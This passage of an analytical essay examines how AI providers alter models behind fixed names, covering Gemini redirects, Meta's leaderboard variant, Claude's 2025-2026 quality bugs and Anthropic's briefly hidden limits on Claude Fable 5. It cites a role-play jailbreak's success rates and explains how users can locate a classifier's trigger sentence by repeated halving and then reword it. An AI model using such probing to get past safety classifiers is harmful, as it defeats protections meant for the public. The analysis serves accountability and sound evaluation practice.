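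Others in the forum thread said that 05-06 was worse at long documents and that their own tests had begun to fail. Google had promoted it as better at programming, and it ranked first on a leaderboard for web development. The model could have improved at programming while getting worse at long documents, and a developer who used Gemini to compare legal texts would not benefit from the improvement.

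Google called 03-25 a preview, so customers had less reason to expect stability than with a finished model. The episode still shows that a dated name is only as reliable as the provider's policy for it. Customers need to know that the weights will not change while the name is in use, and what will happen when the provider retires it.

An error from the provider stops the customer's program until someone fixes it, but if the provider redirects the request to another model, the program keeps running and may behave differently. A shop with a simple chatbot might prefer the redirect. A researcher halfway through an experiment would be much better off with the error, because a redirect could mix results from two models in the same data. A provider could let customers choose an error or a redirect with a setting in the request.

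### How long a model name lasts

Google has since redirected finished models as well as previews. The table lists some examples from its announcements.

| Name in the request | Model that answers | Start of redirect | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 | May 6, 2025 | None |
| gemini-3-pro-preview | gemini-3.1-pro-preview | March 9, 2026 | 11 days |
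| gemini-3.7-flash | gemini-3.8-flash | By October 8, 2026 | None in the change log |
| gemini-2.5-pro | gemini-3.8-flash | December 1, 2026 | 29 days |
| gemini-4-argon | gemini-4-carbon | December 15, 2026 (planned) | 14 days |

Google's change log for the Gemini API shows that Gemini 3.7 Flash was released for general use on August 13, 2026, with an introductory price that was to last until the end of December. By October 8, eight weeks later, Google was sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The same day, Google announced a redirect for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which its list of models had described as stable.

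Customers of Gemini 2.5 Pro had a little more warning. On September 18, Google wrote in the log that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it would serve them "until further notice". It announced 2.5 Pro's replacement on November 2, according to the copy of the log in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. From December 1, requests for 2.5 Pro went to 3.8 Flash and were billed at that model's price. Google warned that the new model handled some requests differently and no longer accepted the old sampling settings, so some programs would need changes to keep working.

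A redirect can also change a customer's bill even when the price per token stays the same. Google told customers of Gemini 4 Argon that its replacement, Carbon, could use more reasoning tokens on complex tasks, and advised them to review their settings before the switch, scheduled for nine weeks after Argon's release.

Google's services handle retired model names differently. According to Google Cloud's documentation, a request for a retired model on Vertex AI typically returns an error. The Chinese edition of the Gemini API's deprecation page, *Gemini 弃用*, also says that a model's endpoint stops working once Google shuts the model down. But when Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026, it kept the name working and pointed it to the next version.

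Google also openly offers some model names as aliases. In January 2026, gemini-flash-latest pointed to Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and in May Google moved it to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Customers who use that name have chosen to receive new models as they appear, unlike those who asked for gemini-3.7-flash.

Anthropic's promise not to update the weights behind an existing model ID is stricter, and OpenAI also describes API snapshots as a way to lock a version. Neither promise means the provider will keep the model available forever.

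Some customers still can't tell whether a provider has replaced a model. In *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* (2026), a Gemini customer reported that the results from scoring batches of 33 short audio clips had become less consistent, even though the settings had been the same since April and the temperature was zero. The customer asked whether Google had replaced the model between July 6 and August 6, and whether any model name would always refer to the same model. Either a new model or a change in the serving software could explain the difference.

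### A leaderboard score for another model

Customers often choose a model by its published scores, which are useful only if the tested model is the one customers can use. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised its high rank on LMArena, a site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

Meta had entered a different model, listed on LMArena as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Meta described the entry in fine print as an experimental chat version "optimized for conversationality", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters.

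LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version's answers in them were longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The version Meta released ranked below several older models when LMArena tested it. It placed 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

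Meta disclosed the difference, and a spokesperson said that the company experimented with all kinds of custom variants. But most people who saw the score would have associated it with the model they could download. They could not have checked it by running the released weights, even on a deterministic server, because the score came from a different version. If they got a worse result, they could not have known whether the cause was another model, other settings or a different group of voters. LMArena could settle the question because it had access to both versions.

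The same problem arises when a provider updates an alias after publishing test results. Customers who rerun the test are then measuring a different model from the one that earned the published score. A published score needs an exact version name, and that version has to stay available for as long as people rely on the score.

### The case for changing models without notice

Providers have good reasons to act quickly. If OpenAI had needed to give 30 days' notice, it would have had to leave the sycophantic GPT-4o in place for another month. But the April update was itself unannounced, and OpenAI could have announced both the update and the fix on the day it made each, without delaying either.

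Safety is a stronger reason to limit access to old versions. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 with a well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, that told the model to play an amoral chatbot. With this prompt, the March 2023 snapshot directly answered 78% of harmful questions and the June snapshot answered 31%. While OpenAI offered both, anyone who wanted the weaker protection could request the March version. A provider may also want to delay disclosing a new safety filter for a few days while it fixes the flaw the filter covers, but this doesn't justify never disclosing it.

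A/B tests also need some secrecy, because people who know they have the new version may rate it differently. A company can deal with this by telling users that a test is under way without saying which version they have.

Old models are expensive to keep because a server cannot process requests for two different models in one batch. If a copy of a model takes up eight GPUs and can handle 1,000 requests a minute, an old snapshot that gets only 50 requests a minute still takes up all eight, and each request costs 20 times as much as it would on a full server. Google gave capacity as its reason when it limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users in September 2026.

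Providers retire old models because they are expensive to keep, but returning an error message would free the same eight GPUs as redirecting requests. Google may redirect requests because most customers would rather have a newer model than a broken product. Redirecting also keeps their business, since customers who have to rewrite a program might try another provider.

These changes cause problems for researchers and businesses even when the model improves overall. In Chen and colleagues' study, a program that searched Wikipedia to answer questions matched the correct answer 1.2% of the time with the March version of GPT-4 and 37.8% with the June version, partly because the March version often did not follow the format the program required. A developer who had written code to work around that fault might have found that the workaround caused new errors in June.

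Average scores also hide many changes in individual answers. On questions from a US medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. A hospital that had checked the March version's answers to its own common questions would have had to check the later version's answers too.

The short life of some models is as much of a problem for researchers as unannounced changes. Someone who began a study with Gemini 4 Argon on its release day would have had nine weeks to finish it. Peer review often takes longer than that, so if a reviewer asked for one more experiment, the researcher might no longer be able to run it.

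Google disclosed much of what it changed. In May 2025, its API returned the name of the model that had actually answered, and its change log lists most of the later redirects by date. These disclosures suggest that Google wasn't trying to avoid audits. More likely, it wants to replace its models quickly and doesn't mind if customers know.

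## Claude's drops in quality in 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, many users complained that Claude had become worse, and some suspected Anthropic of weakening it to save money. Both times Anthropic confirmed that something was wrong and published an engineering postmortem. It attributed the 2025 problems to bugs and the 2026 problems to both a bug and its own product decisions.

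Users had made the same complaint in April 2024. Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that tens of thousands of identical servers all loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software, so he saw no way for the model to drift (quoted in Willison, 2024). The 2025 problems came from the software around that file.

### Three bugs in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs. On August 5, Anthropic began mistakenly sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. Those servers gave worse answers to ordinary requests. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31.

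About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Even a low error rate affects many users if they send enough messages. If each message were routed at random with a 0.8% error rate, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. But the routing was "sticky", so once a request had reached the wrong server, later messages usually went there too. Some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic did not publish how many messages were misrouted for each affected user.

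On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured its Google TPU chips. A speed optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

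The remaining bug was in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Claude picks each token at random from the most probable candidates, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to, say, 99%. To find these candidates quickly on TPUs, Anthropic used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. The bug sometimes made this method drop the most likely one. For example, if the candidates are "Paris" at 90%, "the" at 6% and "Lyon" at 4%, losing "Paris" raises the probability of "the" to 60%.

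Anthropic's engineers had already found in December 2024 that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at a temperature of zero, and they had added a workaround. They later traced this to the chip doing some steps with 16-bit numbers and others with 32-bit numbers, so two steps could give different answers for which token was most probable. On August 26, 2025, they released new code that fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. They thought they no longer needed it, but it had also been hiding the compiler bug.

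Anthropic confirmed that the compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. They then switched to an exact method of finding the top candidates, which was slightly less efficient.

### Why the bugs lasted for weeks

The routing bug ran for a month before Anthropic fixed it. Early complaints looked like the usual variation in user feedback, and Anthropic's benchmarks did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them to a routine change made that day.

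The three bugs also produced different symptoms, at rates that varied by platform. Misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service, and it affected less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, so a customer there could truthfully have reported no problem with Claude.

Replaying a bad request seldom helps with faults like these. tianpan.co's *The Bug You Can't Reproduce Because the Model Picked a Different Token* (2026) describes how an engineer usually copies the request from a complaint, gets a good answer and closes the ticket as "cannot reproduce". If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, an engineer who replays a request 20 times has a 15% chance of seeing the fault, and would need 373 replays for a 95% chance.

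The compiler bug was even harder to pin down. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it. Switching on debugging tools could also make it disappear.

A seed alone would not have reproduced the fault, because an engineer who replayed a misrouted request with the same seed on the server it should have gone to would still have got a good answer. Anthropic would also have needed a record of which server had handled the request, and with what software, settings and batch size. With that record and repeatable arithmetic, one user's report of Thai text could have let engineers reproduce the fault and start tracing it.

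InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a simpler criticism from Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News. Hearn saw no sign of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically, and thought Anthropic was relying too much on evaluations of the whole model. This seems fair for the compiler bug, since a test comparing the approximate method with the exact one at the affected batch sizes could have caught it without a benchmark.

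### How many questions a small drop takes

Anthropic itself concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The arithmetic is unforgiving when the drop is small. Suppose that a model answers a share $p_1$ of questions correctly before a change and $p_2$ afterwards. A tester who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop needs about this many independent questions for each version:

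$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Questions per version |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | about 290 |
| 80% | 75% | about 1,100 |
| 80% | 77% | about 2,900 |
| 80% | 79% | about 25,600 |

Testers often ignore this. *evalci* (2026), the paper accompanying a model-comparison software library of the same name, reanalyzed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighboring ranks were not statistically significant.

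A fault that affects only some requests is much harder to detect in an average. Suppose misrouting lowered accuracy by ten percentage points on the requests it affected. In the worst hour, average accuracy would have fallen by 1.6 points, and a tester would have needed about 10,000 questions within that hour to detect the drop. At the original misrouting rate of 0.8%, the average would have fallen by 0.08 points, and a tester would have needed nearly four million questions. Tests on separate servers would have missed the misrouting regardless of the number of questions, so Anthropic said it would start running evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

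These figures assume that each question is independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) showed that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the true uncertainty in Anthropic models' scores was three times what the simple formula gave, so a tester would need about nine times as many questions for the same precision. Sticky routing creates the same problem, because a hundred test questions sent in one conversation might all reach the same server, whether or not it is faulty.

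Comparing both versions on the same questions makes a difference easier to detect, but random sampling offsets much of that gain. In an example of Miller's, a tester who can read the exact probability of each correct answer needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference between two models that each average 50%. If the tester sees only one sampled answer per question, Miller's formula gives about 3,900 questions.

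With deterministic serving, a tester could detect a change from one different token, but that wouldn't show whether the model had become worse. Suppose an update changes 8% of answers from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by three percentage points, but the tester still needs about 1,100 questions to have an 80% chance of confirming a decline.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

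The second episode affected Claude Code and two related products. Claude Code sends the user's request to the model along with a system prompt, the earlier conversation and settings such as reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks. Anthropic made three changes to these inputs. The changes did not affect developers who called the API from their own software, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

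| Change | In effect (2026) | What Anthropic intended | What it did not intend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits, at the price of slightly worse answers | Users disliked the trade |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | One clearing, to make a session faster and cheaper to resume | A bug repeated the clearing on every turn |
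| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to April 20 | Less text from Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

Anthropic deliberately traded some capability for speed when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and slightly less capable. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside Claude Code. When users complained, it first made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. It then restored the higher default and called the change the wrong trade-off.

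The caching bug began with an attempt to save computation. Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of a recent conversation so they don't have to reprocess it with every message, and they delete the copy after a period of inactivity. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave the extreme example of a user who returns to a 900,000-token conversation after an hour. The server would have to process the whole conversation again, so the next message would use up a significant part of the user's allowance (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026).

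Clearing the old reasoning once would have reduced the processing needed for that message, but the bug also cleared it on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Each clearing also changed the conversation so that it no longer matched the stored copy, and the server had to process the text again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

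The instruction to be brief limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final answer. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding any harm. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

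Anthropic does not give the size of that evaluation. If the drop was from 80% to 77%, separate tests of 300 questions per version would have detected it only about one time in seven, so it is not surprising that earlier tests missed it.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems through its staff's own use of Claude Code or its evaluations. Many employees were running a different build from the one customers had. An internal experiment also made the caching bug harder to reproduce, and a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug had already passed human and automated code reviews. Anthropic later reran its review tool on the faulty code, and Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant files, while Opus 4.6 did not.

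Staff and customers were using different systems, so random sampling had little to do with this failure. Even a deterministic model would have given the staff the same good answers every time. The staff needed to know exactly which version of Claude Code, system prompt and settings a complaining customer had.

### What outsiders measured

After the 2025 postmortem, an independent group, MarginLab, began testing Claude Code daily on a set of programming tasks (Feedbagel, *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*). In January 2026, weeks before the changes in the second postmortem, MarginLab's tracker showed a drop of about 4% over a month.

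In a discussion reproduced on the link site frontpage, one of the creators of SWE-bench, a related benchmark, objected that MarginLab ran only 50 tasks, once a day. They would have used 300 tasks and repeated them five or ten times daily. MarginLab's own threshold for a significant daily change was 14 percentage points, which is about the margin of error for 50 tasks at 50% accuracy:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.14$$

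A month of daily runs narrows the margin of error to about 2.5 points, so the four-point decline may have been real. An engineer on the Claude Code team replied that Anthropic had introduced a fault on January 26 and removed it on January 28. A two-day fault can't explain much of the decline, because it would have had to lower the score by about 60 points on each day to pull the month's average down by four.

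Cost also limits such checks. MarginLab estimated that running its 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 at API prices. At that rate, 2,900 tasks on one version of Claude Code would cost $5,800 to $8,700.

A more dramatic claim spread in April 2026, when a company called BridgeMind said a retest showed a 98% rise in hallucinations, or made-up answers, from Claude Opus 4.6. Okoth (2026), in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*, reported that the two tests differed in size and that scores had hardly changed on the tasks they shared.

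The largest independent study was Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. It found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing files straight away. According to figures in BlockPort's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized* (2026), which apparently come from the same audit, the number of files Claude read per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, and its measured depth of reasoning had already fallen by about 67% in late February.

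These symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation well, but the February date does not, because the first change Anthropic listed came on March 4. Something else may have changed in February. Session files also depend on what people were working on, so a month of simple edits would lower both measures even if Claude stayed the same. Running a fixed set of tasks before and after would have avoided this problem.

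Other figures from the time are harder to use. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but gives no sample size. It also cites tests by Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of coding tasks and the older Opus 4.1 in 51%. Because those tests compare two models, they can't show whether either changed over time.

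According to InfoQ, some users found that Claude Code passed tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. Anthropic's postmortem does not mention this. The switch was visible only in the detailed logs, so users who didn't read them could easily have blamed Opus for Haiku's work.

### Anthropic's promise about demand

In the 2025 postmortem, Anthropic wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." A reader in the MarginLab discussion pointed out that the sentence could have ended after "quality". Eight days earlier, in its incident log *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had said more broadly that it never intentionally degraded quality because of demand "or other factors".

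The lower default effort in March 2026 is hard to reconcile with that broader version, since Anthropic knew that answers would be slightly worse. In April the company wrote that it never intentionally degrades its "models". This is consistent with the change if the word covers the model itself and not the settings a product chooses for it. Users who just open Claude Code and type are unlikely to make that distinction. (The hidden limits that Anthropic later placed on Claude Fable 5 were intended, but they were not a response to demand.)

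An outsider could test whether quality falls at busy times by giving Claude the same kind of questions at busy and quiet hours. About 2,900 questions at each time would probably be enough to detect a three-point difference. Forum users mostly relied on impressions. One user in Europe thought answers got worse in the afternoon, when Americans start work, but had not measured it and admitted they might just be more tired by then.

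Even a clear difference would not prove the promise false. The compiler bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, and batch sizes depend on how busy the servers are, so quality could have varied with demand without anyone intending it. Only Anthropic's internal records could show what the company intended. The postmortem includes code that reproduces the bug, so an engineer with a TPU could confirm that it was real, but could not learn how often it had made Claude's answers worse.

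### Whether Anthropic was saving money

The suspicion was reasonable. In September 2025 Anthropic's head of reliability, Todd Underwood, acknowledged that the company had been short of capacity for much of July and August. In April 2026 Anthropic told Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. All three changes to Claude Code were likely to reduce the computation a session needed. Because many users pay a flat monthly fee, Anthropic keeps any saving on their sessions.

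One Hacker News commenter argued that shorter waits were a "convenient excuse" for cutting the cost of idle sessions. Anthropic's account does not clearly separate the two. Less computation makes replies faster, uses less of the user's allowance and lowers Anthropic's costs, so all three motives would have led to the same decision.

The bugs are poor evidence that Anthropic secretly reduced quality to save money. Putting Thai characters in an English answer saves nothing and is easy to notice. The caching bug made servers reprocess conversations they could have loaded from storage. After the 2025 episode, Anthropic accepted a less efficient method of choosing tokens, and in April 2026 it reset usage limits for all subscribers. Some customers canceled anyway. A company that wanted to cut quality unnoticed would have done better with a small, uniform reduction.

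Cost did contribute indirectly. The stray characters came from a speed optimization, the compiler bug from a fast approximation, and the caching bug from an attempt to improve efficiency. Engineers under pressure to serve more people with the same chips will make more changes like these, and some will go wrong.

Anthropic's decision to publish is some evidence that it did not wish to avoid scrutiny, though LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) counts seven weeks of reduced quality before the explanation. Nolan reports that the company had at first implied that users were largely to blame. Under that much pressure, a company might publish something whatever its motives. The stronger evidence is that Anthropic disclosed embarrassing facts that outsiders could hardly have found, such as the 30% of Claude Code users with misrouted messages and the 3% loss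 from its own instruction.

Both episodes also took up weeks of Anthropic's engineering time and lost it the trust of some customers, partly because its staff could not reproduce what users were seeing. In April it credited users who sent feedback or posted "specific, reproducible examples" with making the fixes possible. Providers therefore have their own reasons to want faults they can reproduce. Anthropic planned better evaluations, faster debugging tools, stricter checks on system prompts and more staff on the public version of Claude Code, but neither postmortem mentions deterministic serving.

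## The hidden limits placed on Claude Fable 5

Claude's drops in quality in 2025 and 2026 came mostly from mistakes, but in June 2026 Anthropic deliberately made its new model, Claude Fable 5, less useful for a small share of requests and did not tell customers which ones. Anthropic had announced the practice in the model's safety documentation, and it ended the secrecy within two days.

### From launch to apology

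Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organizations can use, with extra safeguards. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

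The 319-page system card, a safety report published the same day, described another safeguard that the announcement left out. It covered work on frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train a model across many machines. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026) copied the original. Anthropic wrote that the safeguard "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would answer the request itself, but less effectively. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

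Protests began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that on Wednesday Anthropic told Fortune it would make the limits visible and apologized for "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on Thursday, describes the new arrangement. In Claude's apps, Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests and the user sees a notice. The API blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason, but developers can choose automatic fallback, and the response then includes a record of this.

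Customers had little time to try this before June 12, when Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 because of a US export-control directive. Access did not resume until July.

The original limits changed how Fable 5 itself behaved, but some news reports misdescribed them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Fable 5 had silently switched to a weaker model. A test for model substitution might have caught such a switch.

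### How the limits worked

Anthropic named three possible methods but did not say which it used. The simplest, prompt modification, changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction the customer can't see.

Another is a steering vector, a list of numbers that the server adds to the model's internal values as it runs. If $h$ stands for the values at one layer, $v$ for a direction linked to some behavior and $\alpha$ for the strength of the push, the model continues with

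$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A small $\alpha$ shifts the model's behavior slightly, while a large one can make its answers incoherent.

The remaining method, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the originals unchanged. A common version replaces a table of weights $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are much smaller tables. If $W$ has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ might hold 160,000 in total. A server can therefore keep the extra weights in memory and use them only for flagged requests.

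All three methods still use the full model to write the answer. They save almost no computation, so cutting costs is a poor explanation for these limits.

A customer would have received an ordinary-looking answer under the name claude-fable-5. Language models often fail at difficult engineering, and their answers vary, so one bad answer would not have revealed the safeguard. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. Anyone who saw such failures in a finished product would probably have assumed the problem was too hard for the model.

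Even a careful test would have had trouble detecting the hidden limit. Suppose Fable 5 normally completes 80% of a team's tasks and the limit reduces this to 60%. By the formula used for Claude's earlier drops in quality, the team would need about 80 tasks with the limit and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the team could not sort its tasks into those groups because it did not know which ones the classifier had flagged.

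Outsiders testing ordinary requests would rarely have encountered the limit. It affected 0.03% of traffic, so they would have needed to send about 10,000 random requests for a 95% chance that at least one was affected.

That low average could hide a large effect on a few customers. Suppose all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent 0.1% of all traffic, Anthropic would have limited 30% of their requests. If they sent 1% of all traffic, it would have limited 3%.

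Reproducible outputs alone would not have exposed the limits. Fable 5 had them from its first day, so a repeated request could have returned the same weakened answer. A published commitment to the weights would not have helped either if Anthropic had used a hidden instruction or a steering vector, since neither changes the weights. A code that accurately showed how the server had handled each request would have exposed the limits immediately.

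Anthropic intended to conceal when it applied the policy, but it disclosed the policy itself before anyone complained, which is good evidence that it did not intend to keep the policy secret. Customers who read the system card learned that some answers might be deliberately weak, but they could not tell whether theirs were.

### Anthropic's case for secrecy

Anthropic restricted this work because it thought Fable 5 might help other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. It says in the revised card that it is uncertain how severe this risk is. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted to enforce that rule against those most willing to break it. It also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it did not want to help foreign adversaries improve their AI chips.

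In a statement on X, which Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic gave its reasons for hiding the limits.

The reasoning for hiding the limits began from the premise that people can probe a visible safeguard. Suppose a request has 16 sentences and one of them triggers the classifier. A user can find that sentence in four attempts by sending half of the sentences, then half of the half that triggered it, and so on, and can then reword it. If the limit is hidden, the user sees only an answer that might be slightly worse than usual, and may need dozens of attempts to learn whether a request triggered the classifier, which a visible notice would have shown in one.

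A visible safeguard therefore has to withstand rewording, which takes time to get right, and it usually has to cover a wider range of requests, including harmless ones. Anthropic argued that a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which would let it release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives (legitimate requests that the classifier flags by mistake). When it reversed the policy, Anthropic warned that visible limits would be easier to work around and would cause more false positives while it improved the classifiers, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026).

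The argument about probing is sound, but it doesn't follow that secrecy did less harm. Anthropic had estimated how many requests it would limit, but not how many of those would be mistakes. The limits would affect about 300 requests in a million. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless request in 10,000, about 100 of those 300 would be mistakes. Customers can't report a mistake they don't know about, and Anthropic had relied on users' reports to fix Claude Code only two months earlier.

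A false positive also wastes more time when it is hidden. A user who sees a refusal can try another model within minutes, but one who receives a subtly bad design might spend days on it. A visible filter could therefore block ten times as many legitimate requests and still waste less time overall.

Anthropic's other safeguards suggest that visible limits can survive probing. Anthropic expected determined attackers to target its cybersecurity classifiers, yet it told users whenever those classifiers flagged a request. More than 1,000 hours of testing in an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one. Anthropic also keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to help it detect attacks spread over many requests, which gives it another way to notice probing. Hiding the frontier-development safeguard mainly let Anthropic launch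 it sooner.

### The critics' replies

Ready (2026) helped to spread the passage with the post *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, which argued that customers could no longer tell why the model had failed. The model might be confused, the problem might have no solution, or a hidden policy might have weakened the answer. Ready runs a small travel company that trains its own models to rank search results. Anthropic's examples of frontier development were much larger projects, but Ready thought the boundary was unclear and would become less clear as ordinary companies adopted techniques from AI laboratories.

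Even some people who accepted the restriction objected to hiding it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from developing frontier models with Fable 5, even if some of them were competitive, but he called hiding the restriction a serious mistake.

Two other critics, both quoted by Goldman, saw the restriction itself as a way to hold back rivals. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while Anthropic's lead grew. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolistic behavior.

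Howard's objection also applies to visible limits. Hiding them puts a rival at a further disadvantage, because it may keep paying for weakened help instead of switching to another supplier, as it could after an open refusal.

The limits could cost any customer money, not just rivals. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens at launch, and Anthropic announced no discount for limited answers. A job that produced two million output tokens would cost $100, so a team that ran it four times because the results were poor would pay $400, plus the cost of its input, for answers that Anthropic had deliberately limited. This fits the definition of moral hazard in one respect, since the customer could not observe what Anthropic was doing. But Anthropic had little to gain from the extra tokens because it expected to limit so few requests.

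The reversal addressed the complaints about trust and payment but not the one about competition, because Anthropic kept the restriction. Willison thought dropping it entirely would have been much better.

### Visible limits on later models

Once Anthropic records each fallback, it can measure what a safeguard costs. Anthropic ran both versions of the model on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 programming tasks, with five attempts at each. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its attempts. If its other attempts went as well as Mythos 5's, those that fell back lost an average of

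$$\frac{88.0 - 84.3}{0.209} \approx 18 \text{ points}$$

Part of the difference may be chance. But the fallback rate on this test was much higher than the 5% of sessions Anthropic expected in normal use, so a programmer's experience could differ a lot from the average customer's.

Users can also overlook or misunderstand a visible fallback. When Fable 5 returned in July, many thought it had become less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking group found within a day that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Nobody could have identified the original hidden limits as clearly or as quickly.

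Anthropic published scores for Fable 5.1, released in September, alongside those for Mythos 5.1. paddo notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on a version of Terminal-Bench because of cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, with fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. The summary mentions no limit on frontier AI development. The card also has a section on how fallback affects the model's behavior.

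Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise attributes Fable's suitability for general use to its cybersecurity and biology safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the newest system card, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the models differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive on Mythos 5.2, mainly in those two areas.

These descriptions include no hidden intervention, but they don't rule out Anthropic ever using one. The closest Anthropic has come to promising that it won't is its June statement that customers "should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." Customers cannot independently check whether it is keeping to this.

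### Secrecy as protection against copying

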